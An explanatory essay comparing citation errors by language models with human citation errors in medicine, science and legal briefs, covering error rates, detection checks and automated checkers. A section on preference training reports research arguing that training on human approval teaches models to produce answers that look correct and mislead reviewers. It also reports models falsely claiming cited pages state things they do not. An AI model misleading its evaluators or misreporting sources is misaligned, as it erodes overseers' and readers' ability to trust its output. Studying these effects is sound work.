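# Are errors from preference-trained language models harder to detect than human citation errors?

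## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A citation error is a mistake in how a text refers to its sources or reports what they contain. Such errors are common in human writing. Baethge and Jergas (2025) estimate in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* that about one in six statements that rest on a cited source in medical journals is inaccurate in some way. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also misreport sources and sometimes cite works that do not exist. Developers adjust most of these models by preference training, which steers a model towards answers that people like. People have repeatedly argued that this method makes errors rarer but harder to spot, because it rewards whatever a reviewer accepts.

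### Kinds of error

Suppose a review article contains this made-up sentence: "Zinc shortens colds (Adams 2011, p. 412), prevents them in schoolchildren (Brown 2015) and is safe at high doses (Clark 2019)." Adams did report shorter colds, but on page 421. Brown's paper is real, but it is about adults with a skin disease and doesn't mention colds. Clark's paper does not exist.

The wrong page number is a *bibliographic error*, a mistake in a detail such as the author, year or page when citing a work that exists. The use of Brown is a *quotation error*, a claim that the cited source does not support, with or without quotation marks. Clark is an *invented reference*, a citation of a work or court case that does not exist.

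A quotation error is major if the source does not support the claim at all, and minor if only a detail is wrong. Baethge and Jergas take examples of both from an early study by De Lacey and colleagues. In the major example, some authors had written that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the condition. In the minor example, another author wrote of "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. No definition has universal support, and two people judging the same quotation occasionally disagree. In the studies that measured agreement, it averaged 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Many studies also count it as an error when a writer cites a review article for a finding that the review took from elsewhere. This practice falls outside the definition above because the review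 does contain the claim.

Legal citations go wrong in the same ways. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI systems that do legal work, gives an example in which a model cites Article 1300 of a civil code with only 1,260 articles. An article is the unit lawyers look up in a code, so a non-existent one is best treated as an invented reference. In another example, the model cites a real article on joint marital property as if it governed joint marital debts. A model can also name the right article but the wrong paragraph.

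Bibliographic errors are harder to distinguish from invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education research, describes a reference that has the title and venue of a real publication but lists only wrong authors. The study classifies it as hallucinated, the usual word for false output from a language model. By the definitions above, it is a bibliographic error, though a serious one, because the work exists and a reader can find it.

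This choice changes the numbers a lot. For *Citing Less Critically* (2026), researchers had six models fill in citations for the same passages, searched a scholarly database for the titles, and then audited 100 of the unmatched titles from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Of these, 28 were inventions, 51 were real works with garbled titles, and 21 were real works with correct titles that the search had missed. The study counts both the inventions and the garbled titles as hallucinated, for a total of 79, whereas counting only the inventions would give 28. The 21 correct titles also show that a failed lookup does not prove that a work is invented. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) addresses this problem by counting only the rise in unmatched references above the level before language models came into wide use. This method gives an estimate for a whole body of literature but does not identify which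 individual references are false.

### Depths of review

A reviewer can examine the zinc sentence in three ways. A *reading check* means reading only the text. An *existence check* means looking up whether each cited work exists. A *source check* means comparing the claim with the cited work.

How hard an error is to detect depends on the check, so it makes little sense to call an error "hard to detect" without naming the check. Clark 2019 may look perfect and still fail an existence check that takes a minute. Brown 2015 passes that check because the paper is real, and only someone who opens it will find that it has nothing to do with colds.

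Invented references are hard to detect by reading alone because their parts are often genuine. A manual inspection in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found author lists assembled from plausible surnames in the field, credible venues attached to titles they had never published, and titles that nearly paraphrased real ones. Each part looked right, but no real work matched the combination. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found references to non-existent works in nearly 300 papers published by three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Looking up the references should have exposed most of these, so few reviewers probably did so. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a survey of researchers that is consistent with this, in which 77%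 of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

However, confirming that a court case does not exist can take considerable time and is harder without a subscription to a commercial legal database, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They also planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and had AI systems with search tools look for them. Their best system reliably found non-existent cases. The version built on GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the passages that misstated what a real case had decided. It caught only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, the least harmful kind of error, partly because page information for court decisions is hard to get for free.

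A percentage of this sort is a *detection rate*, the share of actual errors that a given reviewer flags using a given check. A detection rate means little without the *false alarm rate*, the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. How many errors get into print depends on the *missed-error rate*, the number of errors that pass review as a share of all items reviewed.

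*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) shows how much these rates can differ. Badalova and Mayr ran five automatic reference checkers on 104 references they had already verified by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from wrong authors to works that nobody could find. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Missed-error rate |
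|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 1.0% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 1.9% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 3.8% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 8.7% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 14.4% |

The test set is small and comes from only three documents, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it also flagged half of the good ones.

The missed-error rate ties frequency and detectability together:

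missed-error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Even if a model's citation errors are harder to detect than people's, fewer may reach the reader if the model makes fewer of them. In an invented example, people misreport 16 citations in 100 and reviewers catch half of the errors, so 8 remain. A model misreports 8 in 100 and reviewers catch a quarter, so 6 remain. If reviewers caught none of the model's errors, 8 would remain, the same number as for people. The model leaves more errors in the text than people do only when the share of errors that reviewers miss is larger by a greater factor than the error rate is smaller.

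Two of the sources use "false positive" for opposite mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses "false positive rate" for the share of wrong outputs that human evaluators approve, which is one minus the detection rate. Badalova and Mayr use "false positive" for a sound reference that a tool flags.

### Preference training

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method known as RLHF, describes the next steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. Then people compare different answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.

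Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard version, if answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance that a person will prefer either answer, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance that they will prefer the higher-scoring one. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because without that limit the model learns to write bad answers that score well. Some newer preference-training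 methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the comparisons.

The formula has no term for truth. Accuracy affects the score only to the extent that the people comparing the answers noticed it and cared about it. In a 2024 comment that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model a proxy for "what looks good to humans" rather than for solving the problem.

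Human approval is only one influence on current models. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Some developers use only such tasks in the final stage of training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, states that every training prompt in that stage had an automatic correctness check, so the developers never trained a reward model. Larger companies report a mix of methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers and says that later training aimed at the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model also mentions preference data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason at length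 before it answers.

Many systems also search for sources while they write, which should change the mix of errors. A model that has retrieved a real paper should be less likely to invent one, but it can still misreport the paper's contents, and checking that the paper exists won't catch that error.

### The argument as four claims

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) contains an early version of the argument, that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and harder for the people rating its answers to spot. Wen and colleagues explained how training on human judgement can reward a model for answers that look correct but are not. By 2026 the idea had reached the general press, in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). Redwood Research's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* contains a more pointed version.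 The researcher who wrote it found that AI output was improving faster in how good it seemed than in how good it was, especially on tasks that are hard to check. This finding rests mostly on the researcher's own work with two Claude models on unusually hard tasks. The researcher tentatively blames the way developers grade such tasks in training, which covers more than approval by human raters.

Four separate claims are packed into this:

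1. Frequency: language models misreport their sources less often than people do.
2. Detection: a reviewer using the same check is less likely to catch a given model error than a given human one.
3. Cause: training on human approval is what makes the model's errors harder to catch.
4. Scoring: evaluations that rely on reviewers therefore overstate how reliable the models are.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A model that invented a third of its references, each in flawless form, would support the detection claim under a reading check but refute the frequency claim. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the five models released in 2026 fabricated a similar share, 35.3%, of the references researchers requested. This figure is not comparable to the one in six for medical journals, because it counts works that do not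 exist, while the journal figure counts claims that the real works cited do not support.

Even a claim of "fewer errors" needs a denominator. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 more accurate overall than its predecessor but slightly more prone to false factual statements. Both can happen if a model declines fewer questions, because answering more of them can increase the number of correct and false answers.

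Ordinary text prediction, rather than preference training, may explain why invented references are hard to detect. References follow rigid templates, and *GhostCite* (2026) attributes the convincing look of invented ones to text prediction, which reproduces a template whether or not the cited work exists. If that is the whole explanation, a model that had never undergone preference training would produce fakes that are just as hard to spot by reading. *Counterarguing johnswentworth on RL from human feedback*, a forum post, makes a related objection to the broader worry that approval training teaches models only to look good. It argues that whether a model learns to deceive its reviewers is an empirical question. Comparing models with people cannot show whether preference training is the cause, because the two differ in far more than that training. The informative comparison is between the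 same model before and after preference training. Wen and colleagues made that comparison, but with reading-comprehension questions and computer programs instead of citations.

A reviewer who misses errors and raises no false alarms will overstate the reliability of any work they review, including work by people, so this effect does not require preference training. False alarms have the opposite effect. RefChecker missed one of the 33 bad references in the test, but it passed only 36 of the 104 references when 71 were sound. A score based on its verdicts would have made the documents look about half as reliable as they were.

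## How often journal articles misrepresent their sources

To claim that language models misreport their sources less often than people do, we need an error rate for people, and medicine has the most measurements. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies that checked claims in medical publications against the sources cited for them. The studies covered 32,074 of these claims, called quotations. The pooled estimate is that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%), with major errors in 8.0% and minor errors in 7.8%.

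Medical authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average, so an article with 50 references contains about 78 quotations. At these rates, 13 of them are wrong, including six with major errors. In an earlier study of psychiatry papers, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong quotations to be highly important to the citing paper's message, 74% to be of intermediate importance and only 5% negligible.

The confidence interval applies to the average error rate, and individual studies vary much more widely. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a similar new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some of this variation probably comes from the choice of journals. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) compared two studies of orthopaedic journals that found error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. Two journals appeared in both studies, and their rates hardly changed: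 22.8% and 20.0% for one, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other. A journal's prestige is a poor guide to its accuracy, since error rates fell only slightly as impact factors rose.

Differences in checkers' judgments add to the spread. Their agreement averaged 0.73 out of 1, but it was only 0.26 for minor errors in the one study, from an earlier review by the same two researchers, that measured agreement on major and minor errors separately. Checkers can usually tell whether a source contradicts a claim once they open it, but whether the "42 patients" in De Lacey's example is an error or a harmless slip is more a matter of judgment. The 8.0% for major errors is therefore the more reliable figure.

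Baethge and Jergas found no improvement between 1984 and 2022, the years in which the checked quotations appeared. The estimated trend is almost flat, but its confidence interval is wide. Over the whole period, the odds of an error could have fallen by about two-thirds or doubled. Nearly all of this text predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the errors are human and can be compared with those made by AI.

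### Why earlier estimates differ

Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated a much higher error rate, 25.4%. In 2017, Mogull put the rate at 14.5%. Most of the difference comes from the denominators the reviews used, not from changes in the accuracy of medical writing.

An article with 100 references and an average of 1.56 quotations per reference contains 156 quotations. If 25 of them are wrong, dividing the errors by the number of references gives 25%, while dividing by the number of quotations gives 16%. Only the second figure is a true percentage, because the first method would give an error rate of 156% if every quotation were wrong.

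Most of the original studies divided errors by the number of references, because their researchers sampled from the reference list and reported the sample size. In the raw numbers from 15 studies, Mogull found 804 errors for 3,337 references, a ratio of 0.241. For studies that had not reported their number of quotations, Mogull assumed 1.66 per reference, an estimate based on four studies that had. This gave a total of 5,535 quotations and an error rate of 14.5% per quotation.

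Baethge and Jergas adopted the same correction in 2025, with a ratio of 1.56. When they applied it to the 28 studies from their first review, the estimate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%, almost the same as the new estimate for all 46 studies.

The correction may be too large, though, because it assumes that the researchers checked every quotation of each sampled reference. According to Mogull, many studies recorded only one quotation per reference, and at least one used the first it found. A researcher who checks one quotation for each of 100 references has checked 100 quotations, so raising the denominator to 156 adds 56 that nobody checked. The results are consistent with this problem. The 22 studies whose denominators Baethge and Jergas had to estimate had an error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the 24 that reported enough data. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 to undo the correction gives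 19.8%, which removes most of the gap.

However, four of the studies in Mogull's review inflated the count by recording the worst error whenever a reference had several. Baethge and Jergas still think their figure is more likely too low than too high, and the gap between the two groups of studies supports them. The true rate in medicine could be closer to one in five than one in six.

The reviews also differ over secondary citations, in which a writer cites a review article for someone else's finding. Baethge and Jergas include them in their error total and put them at 5.3% of quotations. Mogull counted them separately wherever the data allowed, because nobody had checked whether the claims were accurate. Mogull's 14.5% better matches the definition of quotation error given earlier, which excludes secondary citations, but Baethge and Jergas's 2025 review covers three times as many studies.

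### Other fields

Smith and Cumberledge (2020) checked 250 random citations from five of the most prestigious general science journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and reported an error rate of 25% in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*. According to a breakdown in Times Higher Education, about half of the errors (12.9% of all citations) were claims that no outside source could have confirmed, which partly explains why the rate looks much worse than medicine's. For example, some papers replaced their methods section with one sentence stating that they had followed another paper's methods. The other paper can show what its own researchers did, but not that anyone else did the same. Another 8.5% of all citations lacked support, and 3.6% had a minor error. Without the unconfirmable claims, the error rate would be about 12%.

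Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024) examined 3,347 claims in 89 psychology articles for *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*. They found that 9.5% completely mischaracterised the earlier research and another 9.3% left out important nuances. In ecology, Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations. According to *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, they found that 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim in any way and 11.1% were open to more than one reading.

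These studies all relied on outsiders to judge whether a source supports a claim. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, asked the sources' own authors. They collected citations from open-access journals, removed self-citations, and emailed each cited article's corresponding author a passage that cited it. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. The rate ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

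Only about 2% of those invited took part, which the researchers blame mainly on spam filters, so the respondents may not be typical. They were also more lenient than a strict checker would be. Nearly a quarter thought the citing article oversimplified their work, but 44% of those still called the citation appropriate. Wakeling and colleagues suspect that such differences between judges explain much of the variation in earlier studies.

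The results line up better when the worst errors stand apart from the rest:

| Field | Source | Items judged | No support at all | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Baethge and Jergas | 32,074 | 8.0% | 16.9% |
| General science | Smith and Cumberledge | 250 | 8.5% | 25% |
| Psychology | Cobb and colleagues | 3,347 | 9.5% | 18.8% |
| Ecology | Todd and colleagues | 306 | 7.2% | 18.3% |
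| All disciplines | Wakeling and colleagues | 2,648 | 8.1% | 16.6% |

The 8.1% in the last row is the sum of the 6.5% of authors who said their article was unrelated to the claim and the 1.6% who said it contradicted the claim. The general science figure excludes claims that no source could have confirmed, and the ecology total excludes secondary citations. Because definitions differ across rows, the close match between the major error rates is partly luck. Still, in five estimates made with different judges and methods, the share of citations with no support falls between 7% and 10%, whereas the totals range from 16.6% to 25%. A comparison with language models should therefore use major errors where possible.

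Pavlovic and colleagues found a lower error rate in a large biomedical study. They examined 7,438 citations of 27 highly cited articles that members of their team had written, and found errors in 9.2%. When the team's reviewers suspected an error, they consulted the cited article's first author. This step could only lower the rate, because it could clear a suspected citation but could not add an error the reviewers had missed.

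Jergas and Baethge suggested that the footnotes common in the humanities might make it harder to get away with a misleading citation, because they give the writer room to explain what the source contributes, but they knew of no study that had tested this. Cumberledge, Smith and Riley (2023), in *Unverified History*, later checked citations in five leading history journals and found errors in 24.27% of them. This is probably an underestimate, because some of the field's citation conventions made checking difficult. The rate is nearly identical to the one in the general science study, which two of the same researchers carried out, so the comparison shows no sign that footnotes reduce errors.

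### How writers come to misreport sources

Many writers probably cite works they have not read. The best-known estimate comes from Simkin and Roychowdhury, who studied how misprints spread through physics references. In the made-up sentence about zinc, the writer cited page 412 of Adams when the finding was on page 421. If ten later papers also give page 412, their authors most likely copied the reference from each other instead of each making the same mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated from such misprints that 70% to 90% of citations are copied from other papers' reference lists, and concluded that the writers had not read the originals. Jergas and Baethge point out that this conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a person can read a paper and still copy its details from someone else's list.

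More direct evidence comes from citations of a commentary that criticized the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of observational studies. According to Wakeling and colleagues, Stang and colleagues found that 98% of the indirect quotations of the commentary in systematic reviews presented it as supporting the scale's use. They concluded that the vast majority of those who cited the commentary had not read it. This is an extreme case, and Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of single sources from their average because researchers tend to pick articles already known for being misquoted.

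Other writers seem to read only the title or abstract. One respondent to the survey by Wakeling and colleagues thought that a paper had cited their article only because its title contained the word "transporter". Respondents were less likely to find a citation appropriate when it served as general background (69%) than when it supplied a method or data (76%), perhaps because a writer has to understand a source to use its method but can cite it as background without doing so.

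Writers who cite a finding secondhand can repeat earlier errors and add new ones. *Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals* covers 334 citations of review articles, of which 22% credited the review with a finding it had taken from another paper. A further 15% misreported the review. One article cited a review of plankton research for activation energies of 0.65 and 0.32 electronvolts, but neither number appears in the review. *Telephone Games* documents how errors spread in this way for the inverse efficiency score, which psychologists use to combine speed and accuracy. Most users relied on what earlier users had written about the score without checking the primary sources, and many credited it to the wrong article.

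Some errors have more innocent causes. An author may reorganise a paragraph during revision and leave a reference attached to the wrong sentence, or misunderstand a badly written source. Other errors involve motive. Jergas and Baethge mention that authors may want to credit a colleague, add references that a reviewer or editor asked for, or read a paper as they would like it to be, often unconsciously. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, and the lists of causes rest largely on the experience of researchers and editors.

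### Errors that passed review

Most of the studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled examined peer-reviewed research articles. Their 16.9% is therefore the share of quotations that were still wrong after co-authors, reviewers and editors had seen the text. In the terms defined earlier it is a missed-error rate, and writers' own error rate before review must be higher if reviewers caught anything:

error rate before review = published error rate ÷ (1 − detection rate)

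If reviewers catch one quotation error in ten, an error rate of 16.9% in published articles implies that 18.8% of quotations were wrong in the submitted manuscripts. If they catch half, 33.8% were wrong. Both estimates would be lower if they accounted for errors that authors introduce while revising.

The real detection rate is probably low. Smith and Cumberledge needed two months for their checks, and Cumberledge told Times Higher Education that it was unfeasible for reviewers or editors to check every citation. One reference was to an old 1,000-page medical textbook and gave no page number. Several respondents to Wakeling and colleagues also doubted that two or three unpaid reviewers could do this checking. Most errors are never corrected after publication. More than half of the surveyed authors had come across a citation that misrepresented their work, but only about a fifth of those had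 ever contacted the citing authors, the editor or the publisher. Some who did reported that nothing happened.

Unlike a model's first draft, a published article has already been corrected for any errors its reviewers noticed. A model whose unreviewed drafts had the same error rate as published articles would therefore be doing at least as well as human authors do before review.

These studies also didn't test whether a reader would have suspected the errors from the text alone. Every rate in the table comes from people who compared a claim with its source or had written the source themselves. Mogull reprints an example of a major error in a sentence that reads perfectly well. One article stated that average blood lead levels in its human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure. The cited source was a study of lead poisoning in rats, and it reported kidney failure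 that persisted after blood lead had fallen to normal.

"Major" describes how far a claim is from its source, which has little to do with how easy the error is to notice. Roughly one quotation in twelve has no support in the cited work, and all of these got past the reviewers. Review also makes the remaining errors harder to spot on average, because authors fix the ones that reviewers notice. Human misquotations may therefore be subtle, as a model's may be. To measure how noticeable either kind is, researchers have to give reviewers texts with known errors and count how many they find.

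## Citation errors in legal briefs before and after AI

Journal reviewers rarely open the sources that an article cites, but opposing lawyers have a reason to check the cases in a brief, because showing that a case doesn't support the other side's argument may win them the point. To learn whether this makes errors in briefs rarer or easier to catch, we would need an error rate for briefs written without AI. An audit of older briefs may exist, but Liu and colleagues do not compare AI errors with one, and neither does *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), which studies whether language models can check legal citations. According to Garner, in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations either. These sources therefore give no error rate for briefs to compare with the one in six for medical journals.

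Most of the evidence on lawyers' own errors comes from people in the profession. In Above the Law's *Lawyers Can Innocently Cite To Nonexistent Authorities*, the lawyer Jordan Rothman reports finding citation errors in judges' opinions and warns against copying citations from them. A court once pointed out an inaccurate citation in a brief by Rothman's team, and Rothman concluded that a colleague under time pressure had typed the wrong page number. Other lawyers cite cases that barely relate to their point, or splice quotations from different opinions. Garner adds that lawyers have long overstated what cases decided or relied on the publisher's summary at the top of an opinion.

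Outright inventions seem to have been rare. Liu and colleagues give one example, from a federal court in Puerto Rico in 2009.

The same researchers also found human errors by accident. To test AI checkers, they had planted mistakes in excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. The checker built on GPT-5 also flagged passages they had not altered, and some of those flags were correct. The researchers list 17 original errors in 13 briefs. Seven are misspelled case names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. Three are wrong volume numbers, two are wrong page numbers, and five are small changes to a quotation, such as "jurisdiction over all" for "jurisdiction of all".

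Another 22 passages remained ambiguous. Three cited cases that the researchers could not confirm but did not want to call non-existent. One gave the location "353 S.E.2 19", which is probably missing the "d" from "S.E.2d", the usual abbreviation for a series of law reports.

The 17 slips are not an error rate, because the researchers examined only citations that the checker had flagged as a possible non-existent case, mismatched name or misquotation. They otherwise assumed that the original briefs were correct, so they would usually have missed a case that a lawyer had badly misdescribed. They also chose appellate briefs because they expected these to have good citations. Dividing 17 by the number of citations would therefore give a minimum rate for typing errors in careful briefs, which is almost no help in estimating how often lawyers misstate the law.

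### Five kinds of error in a legal citation

A typical American case citation is "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". After the case name comes the location of the decision, which begins on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports. Page 767 is the *pincite*, the page that supports the lawyer's claim. The court and year come last. Any of these parts can be wrong, and so can the lawyer's account of what the case decided. Liu and colleagues sort the errors that courts have complained about into five types:

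- Non-existent citation. A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", but there is no such case.
- Case name mismatch. A lawyer cited a case called *Tinch* but gave the location of a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
- Incorrect pincite. The researchers changed "830 F.3d at 514" to "830 F.3d at 511", which is the right case but the wrong page.
- Verbatim misquote. A plaintiff quoted a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct from *Chambers v. NASCO*, but the sentence is not in that decision.
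- Content misrepresentation. A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that people suing for defamation must identify the exact words and where they came from. The decision does not discuss this.

Non-existent citations are invented references, and incorrect pincites are bibliographic errors. Misquotes and misrepresentations are quotation errors, although a misquote that keeps the meaning is a minor one. A mismatch may be a bibliographic error, if the writer mistyped the location of a real case, or an invented reference, if a model attached a made-up name to a real location.

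An existence check exposes only non-existent citations and mismatches. To find other errors, someone has to open the decision and read it. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a quick skim can miss a misused case because the case often concerns a related area of law.

### How often models get case citations wrong

Liu and colleagues tested eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They collected court filings that contained AI errors, worked out what prompts might have produced them, and gave every model the same 92 prompts. The models' documents contained more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked these up in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and CourtListener, a free one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the cited location.

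By this measure, the GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of their citations wrong. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.1 is more than a year old, however, and the test did not include other companies' models. The prompts may also be harder than average, since they all came from filings in which AI had already failed.

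The newer models cited more cases per document, and the cases were less familiar. Other decisions had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. Obscure cases take longer to verify, and a longer list gives a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a document has 20 citations and each is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is wrong is

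1 − (1 − error rate)²⁰

or 22% at the GPT-4o rate and 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate. A lawyer who files such a document without checking it would usually be filing at least one bad citation.

These rates leave out real cases that a model has misdescribed. The same paper contains some evidence on those, from older models. Dahl and colleagues had asked several models to state the main ruling of a case, given only its location and year. They labelled an answer as hallucinated when the model's second attempt contradicted it. Liu and colleagues checked 300 of these answers against Westlaw, favouring those without that label. Of the 300, 115 had not been labelled as hallucinated, but only 42 were correct. At least 73 of the 115 consistent answers were therefore wrong, so an answer that a model repeats is not necessarily right.

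Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models without access to search. They described the issues in a real court decision and asked each model which cases the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. A low score does not necessarily mean that a model invented cases, since it could name a real and relevant case that the court happened not to cite. For 20 of the 21 models, at least 94% of poor answers named specific cases instead of admitting uncertainty, so a reader would get little warning of which answers to doubt. Instructions to admit uncertainty made the models do so more often but did not make their citations more accurate.

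Search tools help but do not remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering. More recent tests found other kinds of errors. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. They also conceded points that their client didn't need to concede. The briefs they wrote cited real cases and could pass for ordinary legal writing.

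### How well automated checkers find each kind

Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short texts to measure how well AI can catch these errors. The set contained 1,000 excerpts from the old appellate briefs, half with planted errors, and 300 statements of rulings written by the models. They tested five models on 390 of the texts. Each model worked as an agent with up to 30 steps per text to search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and take notes. The table shows the detection rate for each kind of error.

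| Error | GPT-5 | Four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 58–97% |
| Case name mismatch | 97.1% | 53–94% |
| Content misrepresentation | 84.0% | 50–56% |
| Verbatim misquote | 82.6% | 33–67% |
| Incorrect pincite | 18.2% | 16–26% |

GPT-5 caught 82.8% of all errors with these tools and 63.1% without them. It did well largely because it kept reading after finding a case. Almost half of its steps were searches inside a decision it had already opened, compared with 16% for the weakest model.

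GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that were right, was 47.6%. Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. The test texts contained 129 correct citations that were not found in CourtListener, and GPT-5 flagged 24% of them, while one of the weaker models flagged 66%.

Precision would be even lower in real documents, because errors are rarer there. About 25% of the citations in the full set contained an error. If we treat each citation as one item, GPT-5's results imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 30% of the correct ones. At GPT-5.1's 6.57% error rate, only about one in six of the same checker's flags would be right, so a person following them up would review about five correct citations for every error found. This estimate is rough because the paper counts passages instead of whole citations.

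In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of their study, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson blame the missed page errors on gaps in free databases, not on the models' ability. Verma's experiment suggests that ability matters too, because Verma gave the models the text of the cited page and they still missed many page errors.

Verma took about 2,750 citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The easiest errors to detect cited a case from an unrelated document. Others cited a different case from the same document, and the hardest changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the cases swapped in from unrelated documents, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5.4 missed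 40% of the wrong page numbers in opinions even when it reasoned at length before answering.

The models seem to have accepted pages that were merely on the right topic. One test used a quotation about reading statements in context, from page 364 of a decision about a Trump casino in Atlantic City. Verma changed the cited page to 371, which describes competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a sentence that does not appear on that page. In about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 claimed that the page expressly stated something that was not there.

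When Verma gave the models stricter instructions to look for the quoted words and not accept a page just because it was on topic, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions, but their false alarm rates rose by 1 to 25 points. Under the original instructions, the most cautious model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged only 4.1% of the sound citations in opinions but also caught the fewest wrong pages there, at 36.5%.

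Some of these apparent mistakes may result from the test's design. Verma treated every original citation as correct, so if a model spotted a real human error, it would count as a false alarm. A changed page might also support the claim. Three legal analysts who judged a sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time.

Neither study shows whether a model's errors are harder to catch than a person's. The errors in Verma's study were all artificial. The misrepresented rulings in Liu and colleagues' set include both planted errors and errors that models made on their own, but the detection rate combines the two. There was no separate group of misrepresentations by lawyers to compare them with.

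### Counts of AI errors in court

The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris whose database lists court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported a total of 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year.

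The quarterly figures have since begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, but delays in recording cases may explain part of it. The four figures add up to 1,390, while the database grew by 1,622 over roughly the same period, so at least 230 of the additions were probably older cases recorded late. The counts for recent quarters may also rise as more cases are found.

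Neither the total nor the trend gives an error rate. A case enters the database only after someone notices the error and a court writes about it, so the expected number of recorded errors is

citations filed × error rate × detection rate × share that a court writes about

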